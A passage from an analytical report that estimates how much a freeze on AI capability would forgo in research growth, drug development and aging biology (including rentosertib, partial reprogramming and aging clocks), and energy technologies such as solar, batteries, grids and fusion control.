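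Most of these rates are lower than the 5.4% in the worked example, which suggests that a β of 3 may be too high for recent decades. If effort grows by 3.6% a year and technology by 1.8%, β is 2, and a multiplier of 1.4 raises technology by 18%, putting it nine years ahead. If effort grows by only 2.7%, β is 1.5, and the gain is 25%, or about twelve years. The six years in the example is therefore closer to a lower bound than a central estimate.

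The size of the gain also depends on how researchers' efforts combine. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of economists' methods for studying individual fields and whole economies, raises research effort to a power λ (lambda). If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles progress, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. A λ of one half would cut the estimated β from 3 to 1.5, and a multiplier of 1.4 would then leave technology 25% higher instead of 12%. The gain is this large only if AI's help avoids such duplication. If thousands of laboratories ask the same frozen model for ideas and get similar answers, the gain is 12% again.

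Research effort may also grow more slowly in future. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, attribute more than three quarters of American growth since 1950 to rising education and a rising share of people in research. Neither can rise for ever, though they expected the number of researchers worldwide to keep growing rapidly for another few decades as China, India and other emerging economies added more. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, adds that the world has missed out on many talented researchers because China and India were poor and women faced barriers to inventing.

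If those sources ran out and effort grew by only 1% a year, a 40% increase would take 34 years. Frozen AI tools would then be worth more, since they would replace growth in research that people no longer provided.

Part of this gain has already happened. In the earlier example of diffusion, a laboratory science now runs at 1.12 times its pace without AI and rises to 1.3 times. The remaining increase is a factor of 1.16, which at a β of 3 raises the eventual level of technology by about 5%. That equals a little under three years of ordinary progress, or about four if research effort grows by 3.6% a year.

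### If AI keeps improving

Continued AI progress raises growth for as long as m keeps growing. In the long run, the growth rate of technology equals the sum of the growth rates of effort and m, divided by β. If β is 3, effort grows by 5.4% a year and m grows by 10%, technology growth eventually settles at about 5.1% a year instead of returning to 1.8%.

The 10% figure is only an illustration. Both cases in the table start at a multiplier of 1.4, and the table shows how many years ahead technology is compared with its path without AI.

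| Years | Multiplier stays at 1.4 | Multiplier grows by 10% a year | Forgone benefit of a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 6.2 |

Over the first decade, the benefit lost to a freeze grows roughly with the square of its length, as in the simpler example that ignored fading. Frozen tools deliver most of what improving tools would in the first year, half over the first five years and less than a third over the first ten.

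The multiplier can't keep growing like this in every field. By the tenth year it would reach 3.8, near the top of the range of 3 to 4 that Anthropic's study gave for biology, chemistry and materials science if AI did all the work that isn't physical. To go higher, AI would have to speed up the physical work too, for instance by directing better robots. If it couldn't, and the multiplier stayed at 3.8, this larger gain would fade in the same way as the smaller one. Technology would end up about 56% above its path without AI, worth roughly 25 years of ordinary progress, and growth would gradually return to 1.8%.

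## Aging biology

Aging biology is the study of why bodies decline with age and whether treatment can slow or reverse the decline. The daily work resembles other laboratory science, so a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.4 is a reasonable first guess for it. But a finding can help people live longer only after researchers turn it into a treatment and test it on patients, which usually takes longer than the discovery.

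### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists look for compounds that change the target's activity and refine the best one into a candidate, which then goes through safety tests in animals. Phase 1 trials check the candidate's safety in a small group of people. Phase 2 trials give the first real evidence on whether it helps patients, and phase 3 trials check that evidence in a larger group before a regulator reviews the drug.

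*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimated the typical length and pass rate of each stage, using industry data and figures from the drug company Eli Lilly. The last column of the table adds what AI has changed so far.

| Stage | Years | Projects that pass | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 4.5 | 51% | 1 to 1.5 years at one AI company |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 | 69% | Little sign of change |
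| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | More drugs pass |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | No clear change |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | Too few drugs to tell |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 91% | Little sign of change |

About one project in 24 passes all six stages. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, and projects often fail there because the target matters less to the disease than researchers had thought.

Clinical development now takes longer than the 8 years given by the table's last four rows. It took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and collects data on them, attributes this to slow enrolment, longer trials and gaps between trials. With ten years for the clinical stages, the whole path takes about 15.5 years.

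AI does little to shorten most of these delays. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists others that come before the trials: 12 to 18 months to get a grant, many months to breed mice with the right genes, and more months for ethics approvals and data agreements. Some animal models of disease give no result until the animals are old, which is a particular problem for aging research.

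Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs with AI. The company is fast largely because it built its own animal facility, gets protocols approved in advance and keeps vets on standby. Other laboratories with enough money could do all of this even if AI stopped improving.

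### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has gone further in development than any other drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The two main approved drugs slow the loss of lung function but don't reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the target. The company's software combined molecular data from patients' tissue with maps of how genes interact and with the text of papers, grants and trial records. The team set the software to rank only kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs can often block, and to favour unfamiliar ones. It ranked a kinase called TNIK first. Biologists had already linked TNIK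 to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose structure other scientists had already published. The first compounds bound tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design fixed these problems.

Insilico went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years, and Insilico Medicine (2026) gives it as 2.5 to 4. The company says its projects now average 12 to 18 months and require only 60 to 200 synthesised molecules each.

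The team also tested its target-finding software by training it on data from before a given date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This is limited evidence that the software finds good targets, because many of the targets that companies take up lead to drugs that fail.

#### The trials

After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial (a small, early version of phase 2) in 71 patients at about twenty sites in China. It randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment, and that patients could stay on their usual medicines.

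The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, four of them while also taking nintedanib, one of the approved drugs. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Doctors regard a change of about 80 millilitres as large enough to matter to a patient.

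The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

The phase 3 trial will give 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and should settle whether the drug works. Insilico launched the trial in July 2026 and planned to enrol the first patient that September. On the company's schedule, the last patient will enrol in November 2028, first results will come in December 2029 and approval will follow in September 2030, four years after the first patient enrols (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

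On that schedule, rentosertib will have taken almost 11 years from the choice of target at the end of 2019. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Enrolling the phase 3 patients takes 26 months, longer than the whole discovery stage. The company expects to need about 50 sites, so each has to find one suitable patient roughly every four months.

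If discovery had taken the usual three to five years, the path would have been 1.5 to 3.5 years longer. AI shortened it by roughly 12% to 25%. The AI used dates from around 2020, before ChatGPT, so today's tools could do more at the discovery stage, but testing in patients would still take time.

#### What a lung drug can reveal about aging

Pulmonary fibrosis is most common in people over 60, and scarring contributes to the failure of many organs in old age. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that scarring plays a role in up to 45% of deaths in industrialised countries. In separate work, Insilico's software had also picked TNIK as a target connected to several hallmarks of aging, the biological changes that researchers regard as its main causes or signs. One hallmark is the build-up of senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and release inflammatory substances. In laboratory models,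 blocking TNIK reduced some of the harmful signals these cells send.

Starting with a lung disease is also practical, because regulators approve drugs for particular diseases and aging isn't one of them. Zhavoronkov calls pulmonary fibrosis a "gateway indication", meaning that approval for one disease would make it easier to try the drug in others.

None of this shows that rentosertib slows aging. Insilico acknowledges that its laboratory findings do not establish the drug as an anti-aging therapy. If phase 3 succeeds, it will show that AI can find a useful target for a disease of old age. Testing whether the same target matters in healthy old people would require separate trials.

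### Reprogramming cells

A more direct attempt to reverse aging uses the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell able to become any type of cell. Completing this reprogramming inside a person would be dangerous, because the cells would lose their function and could form tumours. Partial reprogramming stops earlier, in the hope that the cells become younger while remaining skin cells or nerve cells.

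The factors work badly. They usually convert fewer than 0.1% of treated cells, and conversion can take three weeks or more. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the company and Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up, used AI to redesign two of the factors, the proteins SOX2 and KLF4. OpenAI took a small version of its general model GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. Retro then used the resulting model, GPT-4b micro, to design new versions of the two proteins and tested them in human cells.

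More than 30% of the suggested versions of SOX2 outperformed the natural protein, although they differed from it by over 100 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) on average. Fewer than 10% of candidates typically succeed in conventional screens. For KLF4, the success rate was nearly 50%, compared with one in 19 when experts chose the changes. The best combinations raised the activity of stem-cell markers more than 50-fold. Cells given these combinations also had less DNA damage than cells given the natural factors after Retro treated them with a toxic drug.

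These experiments all used cells in dishes. The 50-fold figure also measures cells' progress towards becoming stem cells. A partial treatment has to stop cells from getting that far, so more powerful factors might be harder to use safely in a person. The DNA-damage result is more relevant to aging, but it comes from a small test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is an investor in Retro.

GPT-4b micro would remain usable in a freeze, though OpenAI has not made it widely available. Researchers could still train a successor on Retro's results under a frontier freeze, but not under a total freeze.

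#### The first human trial

Life Biosciences, a Boston company, is running the first human trial of partial reprogramming. Its treatment, ER-100, uses the natural forms of three Yamanaka factors and leaves out the fourth, MYC, which has the closest links to cancer. Doctors inject a virus carrying the three genes into one eye. The genes switch on only while the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, so doctors can turn them off by stopping the drug.

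The trial treats glaucoma, in which the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain gradually die, and a related condition that suddenly damages the optic nerve. The eye is a sensible place to start because side effects there are less likely to be fatal. In *World-first* (Ledford, 2026), Matt Kaeberlein, who runs a longevity company, says that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high" with a technology at such an early stage.

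In October 2026, the company reported on its first three patients, who all had glaucoma and received the lowest dose. After 56 days, two showed signs of improvement in visual-field tests and none had serious side effects, according to DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026). Results of these tests vary from day to day, so improvement in two people could easily be chance. An independent safety board then let the company triple the dose for the next group, according to 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026). The trial will include at most 18 people and follow them for up to five years.

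ER-100 is also a rough guide to how long such treatments take to reach patients. David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard published results in mice in 2020, and the first patient received the treatment about five and a half years later, in June 2026, after further studies in rodents and monkeys. Retro's proteins date from early 2025, so on the same schedule they would reach a first patient in mid-2030. Ten years of clinical development would then last until 2040. Even this may be optimistic, because Retro had results only in cells.

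### Aging clocks as trial endpoints

Trials of aging treatments would be much faster if researchers didn't have to wait for people to fall ill or die. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate of people in their seventies by a tenth, and 2% of them die each year. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 2,800 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That means following roughly 30,000 people for five years.

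Aging clocks might offer a shortcut. They are statistical models that estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as the proteins in a blood sample. People whose clock age is higher than their real age tend to die sooner and have more age-related diseases.

Insilico applied six such clocks to blood from 42 of the 71 patients in the rentosertib trial, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. Treated patients looked younger than those on placebo on all six clocks. The largest effect came at week four in the group taking 30 milligrams twice a day. On the clocks based on calendar age, these patients were 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected.

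The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt found the agreement between the clocks more convincing than the size of the effect, because different groups had built the clocks in different ways. The agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't come from one badly designed clock, but it doesn't make up for the small sample, since all the clocks were applied to blood from the same 42 people. If the treated patients happened to be recovering from infections when they joined, for instance, every clock might show them getting younger.

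Another problem, which the study acknowledges, is that pulmonary fibrosis causes inflammation that changes the proteins in blood, so a drug that only healed the lungs would also make a patient look younger on the clocks. The largest effect on the clocks and the best reported lung result came from different dosing schedules. That could mean the clocks measured something besides the lungs, but with about ten patients in each group, it could also be noise.

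An aging clock that predicts death well may still be a poor guide to whether a drug prevents it. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large American trial, CAST, then found that the drugs raised the death rate. Regulators accept blood pressure as an endpoint because many trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes and heart attacks. No trial has shown that lowering a person's reading on an aging clock prevents disease or death, and no regulator approves drugs based on these clocks.

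Aging clocks can still help researchers choose a dose or decide which of twenty candidate drugs to test in a large trial. This could prevent years of wasted effort, but it doesn't replace the final trial. Researchers could test the clocks faster by analysing stored blood from finished trials of drugs that prolonged life, and existing AI tools could help with that analysis.

### Success rates of AI-discovered drugs

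AI-discovered drugs have passed phase 1 more often than others but have done no better in phase 2. ProMarket, an economics publication, cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules that had reached trials. In phase 1, 80% to 90% succeeded, compared with about half historically. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which is typical for the industry.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a similar pattern in a newer comparison of small biotechnology companies over the latest three years. Their AI-enabled drugs had a phase 1 success rate of 75%, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs, but the two groups had about the same success rate in phase 2. Success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before.

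The pattern makes sense given how companies use AI. For most of the drugs in Roland's comparison, they used it to design a molecule for a target that researchers already knew. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic, which helps in phase 1. It won't help patients if the target is wrong, and phase 2 is the first trial that can show this. AI also chose the target for a smaller group of drugs, including rentosertib, but there are too few of these to judge.

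The phase 1 advantage may be partly an illusion, because a drug counts as a success when its owner moves it to the next phase, and a small company with one promising drug has a strong reason to carry on. Comparing small companies with each other, as Roland did, removes some of this bias but probably not all. On the other hand, drugs now finishing phase 2 often come from AI several years older than today's. Results for drugs designed with the 2026 tools will mostly arrive in the 2030s, whether or not AI stops improving.

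### Fewer drugs per research dollar

These gains come after a long decline. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law. The fivefold fall that Bloom's team found is smaller, partly because they adjusted spending for skilled wages, which rose faster than prices.

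Over the same decades, chemists learned to make and test compounds far faster, and the cost of reading DNA fell sharply. Scannell attributed the decline partly to tougher regulation, the difficulty of improving on good old drugs that had become cheap, and companies' overreliance on testing huge numbers of compounds. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley argued that what matters most is how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients. In their model, a small improvement in prediction could help more than testing ten times as many compounds. AI that only adds candidates could therefore disappoint as faster testing did.

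The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, according to *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020), partly because genetic evidence helped companies choose better targets. This suggests that better information can raise success rates, which is encouraging for using AI to choose targets.

### What faster discovery is worth

Halving the discovery stage shortens the 15.5-year path by 2.25 years, or about 15%. Every later drug then arrives 2.25 years earlier, but drugs don't arrive more often unless companies use the savings to develop more of them.

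Higher success rates reduce the number of candidates needed to get one drug approved. Suppose companies put one candidate a year into trials against some disease of old age. At Paul's success rates, each has a 12% chance of approval, so it takes between eight and nine candidates on average to get one drug. The table shows the average wait from the start of the first project to the first approval. The last column shows how many more drugs the same budget would produce, based on Paul's cost estimates.

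| Change | Wait for first approval (years) | Approvals for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 1.00 |
| Discovery takes half the time and money | 20.8 | 1.14 |
| Phase 1 success rises from 54% to 75% | 20.7 | 1.15 |
| Both | 18.4 | 1.28 |
| Both, and phase 2 success rises from 34% to 50% | 16.4 | 1.58 |

Raising phase 1 success by 21 percentage points cuts the wait by about as much as halving the discovery stage does. The gain in approvals per dollar is limited because more than half of the cost per approved drug comes after phase 1 and doesn't change. If the shortage is of patients for phase 2 and 3 trials rather than money, the first four rows all have the same number of approvals.

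The fourth row is roughly what current evidence supports, if the phase 1 advantage is real and spreads to large companies. Its multiplier of 1.28 is within the range of 1.2 to 1.4 for laboratory science, although it was calculated quite differently. That gain would undo about three years of Eroom's law at the old rate of decline. The fifth row shows how much more AI could do if it chose better targets, but no trial data yet show that it does.

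### How much longer people would live

More approved drugs add surprisingly little to life expectancy. An adult's chance of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years of age. If medicine cured a disease that causes half of all deaths at every age, people would therefore face the death rates of those eight years younger, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. For a disease that causes a share f of deaths, the gain is

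years gained = 8 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States, so a cure would add about 2.6 years to life expectancy. Heart disease causes slightly more, and curing it would add about 2.9 years. Curing both would add 6.3 years, more than the sum, because a person saved from one could no longer die of the other. Curing a disease that causes 1% of deaths would add about six weeks. These figures assume that each disease causes the same share of deaths at every age, but more detailed calculations give similar results. *In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) puts the gain from eliminating cancer at about three years.

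This arithmetic is the main argument for treating aging itself. If a drug slowed aging by 10% from the age of 50, so that the risk of death doubled every 8.8 years instead of every eight, people would live about two years longer. Slowing it by 20% would add about four years. The drug would also delay many diseases at once, whereas a person cured of cancer may live long enough to develop dementia.

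Goldman and colleagues compared delaying aging with making progress against single diseases in *Substantial Health and Economic Returns from Delayed Aging* (2013). In their simulation of older Americans, delayed aging added 2.2 years of life, most of them healthy, and was worth $7.1 trillion over fifty years. Progress against heart disease or cancer alone achieved much less. Delayed aging also substantially raised the cost of public pensions and health care, although later retirement could offset much of the increase.

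Critics can reply that treatments exist for particular diseases but not for aging. No drug has been shown to slow aging in people, though rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice. Aging may be many loosely related processes with no common cause to treat, in which case the effect of slowing one of them would be closer to that of curing one disease. Healthy people would also have to take an aging drug for decades, so they would accept far fewer side effects than a patient with fatal lung scarring. Pete Williams, who studies nerve damage in the eye, told Ledford he worries that a disaster in the heavily publicised ER-100 trial could harm the wider field.

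The arithmetic is a good reason to fund aging research, but these objections favor testing its treatments on specific diseases first, as Life Biosciences and Insilico are doing. This route is slower, because a treatment that succeeds in one disease must then go through a new trial for the next.

### Ten years of frozen tools

A drug project that started at the beginning of a freeze would probably not finish within ten years. Even one that matched rentosertib's planned schedule would reach approval in about September 2037. So nearly all the new drugs patients receive by the end of 2036 will come from projects already under way, and AI can do little more for those than help run the trials.

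The estimates below compare ten years of frozen tools with ten years without AI.

| Measure | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory progress by the end of 2036 | 11 to 12.5 years' worth | The multiplier reaches 1.2 to 1.4 after five years, then partly fades as research gets harder |
| Extra life expectancy by the end of 2036 | 0 to 2 months | New drugs normally add a year per decade, and AI raises this by up to 15% |
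| Extra approvals from projects started in the decade | 15% to 30% for the same money | Discovery costs half as much, phase 1 success rises to as much as 75%, and phase 2 success doesn't change |
| Extra life expectancy from those approvals, mostly in the 2040s | 2 to 4 months | Each extra drug is as useful as the average one |

The assumption that new drugs add a year of life expectancy per decade is generous. Life expectancy in rich countries has typically risen by about two years per decade, and some of that came from better living conditions, surgery and prevention. The estimates also assume that no treatment slows aging in general. If one of today's candidates slowed aging by 10%, it would add about two years for people who took it from age 50, far more than everything in the table. ER-100 is the nearest thing to such a candidate in human trials, and its three genes come from research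 that predates current AI tools.

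## Energy

Energy can become cheaper or cleaner without a new discovery, unlike medicine, where a new drug requires one. Companies can build more of what already exists, find cheaper ways to make it and run it better. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, reports in *Energy and AI* (2025) that poor insulation and inefficient equipment waste about 30 exajoules a year in heating the world's buildings. That is about 7% of all the energy consumers use, and much of the technology that could prevent the waste is already on sale.

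Discoveries also take a long time to become mass-produced products. Chemists discovered the two main cathode materials in today's car batteries more than 25 years ago, and these took about a decade to reach large-scale production. A company with a new battery has to make tens of thousands of samples over several rounds of testing, and carmakers accept fewer than ten defective cells in a million. AI might find candidate compounds in months instead of years, but the IEA expects it to shorten the demonstration stage only slightly. The IEA expects AI to help more in factories that already make batteries, where software can spot defects in images and help trace their causes.

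### Cost curves for solar panels and batteries

The cost of a mass-produced energy technology tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever built doubles. This percentage is the learning rate, L:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − L)^n

ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap, gives a learning rate of 26% for solar panels from 1976 to 2025. The rate was 24.9% in the 15th edition, two editions earlier, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*. *Scaling Solar* (Kim et al., 2025) gives about 20%. These rates are based on prices, which can change for reasons unrelated to technology. In 2023 and 2024, manufacturers had too many factories and sold panels very cheaply, which raised the measured rate. Prices then recovered slightly, to about 9 cents per watt at the end of 2025.

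Ziegler and Trancik (2021) estimated a learning rate of about 20% for lithium-ion batteries from 1992 to 2016. The average price of a battery pack fell from about $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, in 2025 dollars (Energy-Storage.News, *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*, 2025). In 2026 it rose 5%, from $111 (the 2025 price adjusted for inflation) to $117, only the second yearly increase since 2010 (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026). The causes included tariffs, taxes and a surge in demand for grid storage. An analyst at BloombergNEF, the research firm that collects these prices, says such shocks don't usually change the trend over five to ten years (IT之家, *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟*, 2026).

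A cost curve shows how fast costs fell, but not why. Building more leads to larger factories and more practice, but research was advancing at the same time. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) traced the fall in solar panel costs to its causes. Research and development contributed most before 2001, and after that economies of scale contributed almost as much. For batteries, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) attributed more than half of the fall to research. Much of this research improved products already on sale, and companies paid for some of it from their sales, so the effects of research and building are hard to separate. Half is a reasonable rough estimate of research's share.

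#### What faster research adds

Solar capacity is still doubling roughly every three years, according to an analyst quoted by PV Tech. If this continues for ten years, capacity will double 3.3 times, and panel costs will fall by 63% at a learning rate of 26%. If research causes half of this fall and frozen AI tools make research 1.3 times as fast throughout, costs will fall as if capacity had doubled 3.8 times, and panels will end up 14% cheaper than without AI.

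Growth may well be slower than that. SolarPower Europe, an industry group, expects the world to add 8% less solar capacity in 2026 than in 2025, PV Tech reports. If the world adds 600 gigawatts a year from then on, capacity will rise from about 3.6 to 9.6 terawatts in ten years, which is only 1.4 doublings.

| Technology and growth | Ten-year cost fall without AI | With research 1.3 times as fast | Extra saving from AI |
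|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, doubling every three years | 63% | 68% | 14% |
| Solar panels, steady additions | 35% | 39% | 6% |
| Battery packs, doubling every three years | 52% | 57% | 11% |

The pace of building matters more than AI does in this calculation. Without AI, panels are 44% cheaper with fast growth than with steady additions. If the true learning rate for solar is 20%, the extra saving with fast growth is 11%, the same as for batteries.

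Cheaper panels also do little to reduce the cost of a solar farm. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) estimates that building a large one cost an average of about 69 cents per watt in 2024, so panels at 9 cents per watt account for roughly an eighth. In the fast-growth case, AI lowers the price of panels in ten years by half a cent, from 3.3 to 2.8 cents per watt. Research that makes panels more efficient is worth more, because a farm then needs less land, steel and labour for each watt.

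Differences between countries suggest that much of the cost of solar power has nothing to do with research. Solar power cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* (2026). It cost $36 in China, $65 in Germany and $95 in Central America and the Caribbean. Developers everywhere can buy similar panels, and the Caribbean is sunnier than Germany, so finance, labour, permits and local experience must account for much of the gap.

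Batteries show a similar gap. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives prices of $145 per kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China, and attributes the difference to tariffs, taxes and the cost of building supply chains at home. A North American buyer who could pay the Chinese price would save 39%, over three times the benefit the table shows for ten years of AI-assisted research. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that the installed cost of a four-hour grid battery fell by nearly 30% in 2025, to about $140 per kilowatt-hour.

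### The IEA's estimate for existing AI

The IEA's Widespread Adoption Case comes close to a capability freeze scenario because it includes only AI applications that already work somewhere. It estimates what would happen if they spread across whole industries by 2035. It assumes that companies overcome obstacles such as scarce data and incompatible software, but it allows for regions that lack the necessary digital equipment. It leaves out future inventions and rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper.

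| Area | Gain by 2035 with wide adoption |
|---|---|
| Industry, transport and buildings | 1.4 billion tonnes less CO₂ a year |
| Coal and gas power plants | 6% to 8% more electricity from the same fuel, worth about $40 billion a year |
| Power plant operation and maintenance | Up to 10% cheaper, worth about $40 billion a year |
| Power plant lifetimes | Four years longer, worth up to $35 billion a year |
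| Transmission lines | 115 to 175 gigawatts of extra capacity |

The 1.4 billion tonnes equal about 4% of the energy sector's emissions. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes around 5% from the same report. More efficient power plants would save another 850 million tonnes, but this probably overlaps with the 1.4 billion, because when factories use less electricity, power plants have less coal to save.

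The power plant figures look optimistic next to results from individual sites. A steelworks in Luxembourg saved 3% of its energy by using AI to adjust its processes in real time. A Czech cement plant saved 2.2%, and the IEA reports that further projects could save about 5%. These figures come from published case studies, and companies are more likely to publish successes. For the world's coal and gas plants to gain 6% to 8% on average, AI would have to do better there than it did at either factory. The longer lifetimes are a mixed benefit, because they would keep open 170 gigawatts of coal plants that would otherwise close.

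The scenario fits a frontier freeze better than a total one. Software that runs a cement kiln is trained on months of data from that kiln, so spreading it to a thousand plants means training a thousand small models. A total freeze, read strictly, would forbid this. Under a frontier freeze, companies could keep training these models, and they would have the general models released since the IEA made its estimate in April 2025. The general models could help with jobs the scenario barely covers, such as writing control software and preparing permit applications.

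#### The 2026 update

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published a year later, estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy consumers use worldwide. These savings again depend on removing barriers. Energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

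The update also estimates that if AI made the economy grow faster, energy demand in 2035 would be 1% to 4% higher, which could cancel the whole saving. The extra energy would not simply be wasted, because people would also have higher incomes. AI could also make new deepwater oil projects up to 10% cheaper, and cheaper oil would encourage people to burn more of it.

Adoption is the main uncertainty. The IEA said in 2025 that adoption was not on course to deliver the full savings, and that fewer than 20% of industrial companies had introduced AI tools. Most of the barriers to adoption would remain even if models kept improving. For example, a factory without sensors has no data for any model to use.

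### Results from grids and drilling

The extra transmission capacity would come from a method called dynamic line rating. A power line heats up as it carries current, so operators normally set a fixed limit that is safe in hot, still weather. Cold air and wind cool the line, so it can carry more current. Operators can use sensors and weather data to raise the limit when conditions allow, typically by 20% to 30% for about 90% of the year.

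The savings from individual lines are large. The American company PPL Electric Utilities saved $65 million in a year by relieving congestion on one line. In Norway, the grid company Arva avoided a €30 million upgrade when it connected a wind farm. The equipment typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars per line. The French grid operator thinks fitting it to only 20 of its lines would bring the most benefit.

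However, some companies use dynamic line rating without any AI. AI helps operators decide how to use the extra capacity, for instance whether to take more wind power or import electricity. Crediting AI with the full 175 gigawatts therefore overstates what it adds. The main obstacles to wider use of dynamic line rating are cautious grid companies and regulations that give them little reward for using old lines better.

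Grid operators are most cautious where a mistake could cause a blackout. In an IEA survey of operators in 13 countries, nearly 70% used AI to plan maintenance and operations and 54% to plan new lines, but only 23% used it to run the grid in real time. Regulators require operators to explain their decisions after an incident, and current AI systems can't reliably explain theirs. If later models could, a freeze would give up that benefit.

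Software has also shortened the studies that new power plants need before they can connect to the grid. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, tested a program from the company Pearl Street. The program took about ten days to reproduce a first-round study that had originally taken nearly two years. It relies mainly on automation and fast grid simulation, so it is only loosely an example of AI. Studies are just one part of the wait. American projects that began operating in 2023 had typically applied for a connection about five years earlier, and many also needed permits, transformers and new lines.

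Evidence from geothermal exploration is thinner. Hot rock and water often lie underground with no hot springs above them, and drilling in the wrong place is expensive. In December 2025 the start-up Zanskar announced that its AI models had led it to a hidden geothermal system in Nevada, which it called the first such commercial find in over thirty years. One find is encouraging, but investors need to know how many AI-recommended wells turn out dry. Practice can lower drilling costs here too. Fervo Energy, which drills for geothermal heat in Utah, cut its cost per well from $9.4 million to $4.8 million over its first few horizontal wells there.

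### Fusion

Fusion depends much more on research than solar power does, so it is a good test of what AI can add. Most large fusion experiments are tokamaks, doughnut-shaped chambers in which magnets hold a plasma. A plasma is a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. If the plasma touches the wall, it cools and can damage the machine. A controller prevents this by adjusting the voltages of the magnet coils thousands of times a second.

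#### Learned controllers

Engineers traditionally control the plasma in a tokamak with several separate controllers, such as for its position, shape and current, and have to redesign them for each new shape. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that replaces these controllers. The network was trained in a simulator, where it was rewarded for keeping the plasma close to a target shape and current. The team then connected it to TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, without further training. It controlled all 19 coils, updating its commands 10,000 times a second, and held the plasma in several difficult shapes. In one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

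Physicists who want to try a new plasma shape can describe the target and let the network learn how to reach it, which saves work. But each TCV experiment lasts only a few seconds, and the machine isn't designed to produce energy. The network also learned to control one particular set of coils, so a new tokamak would need a new network. A total freeze would forbid training one, though engineers could still use traditional controllers.

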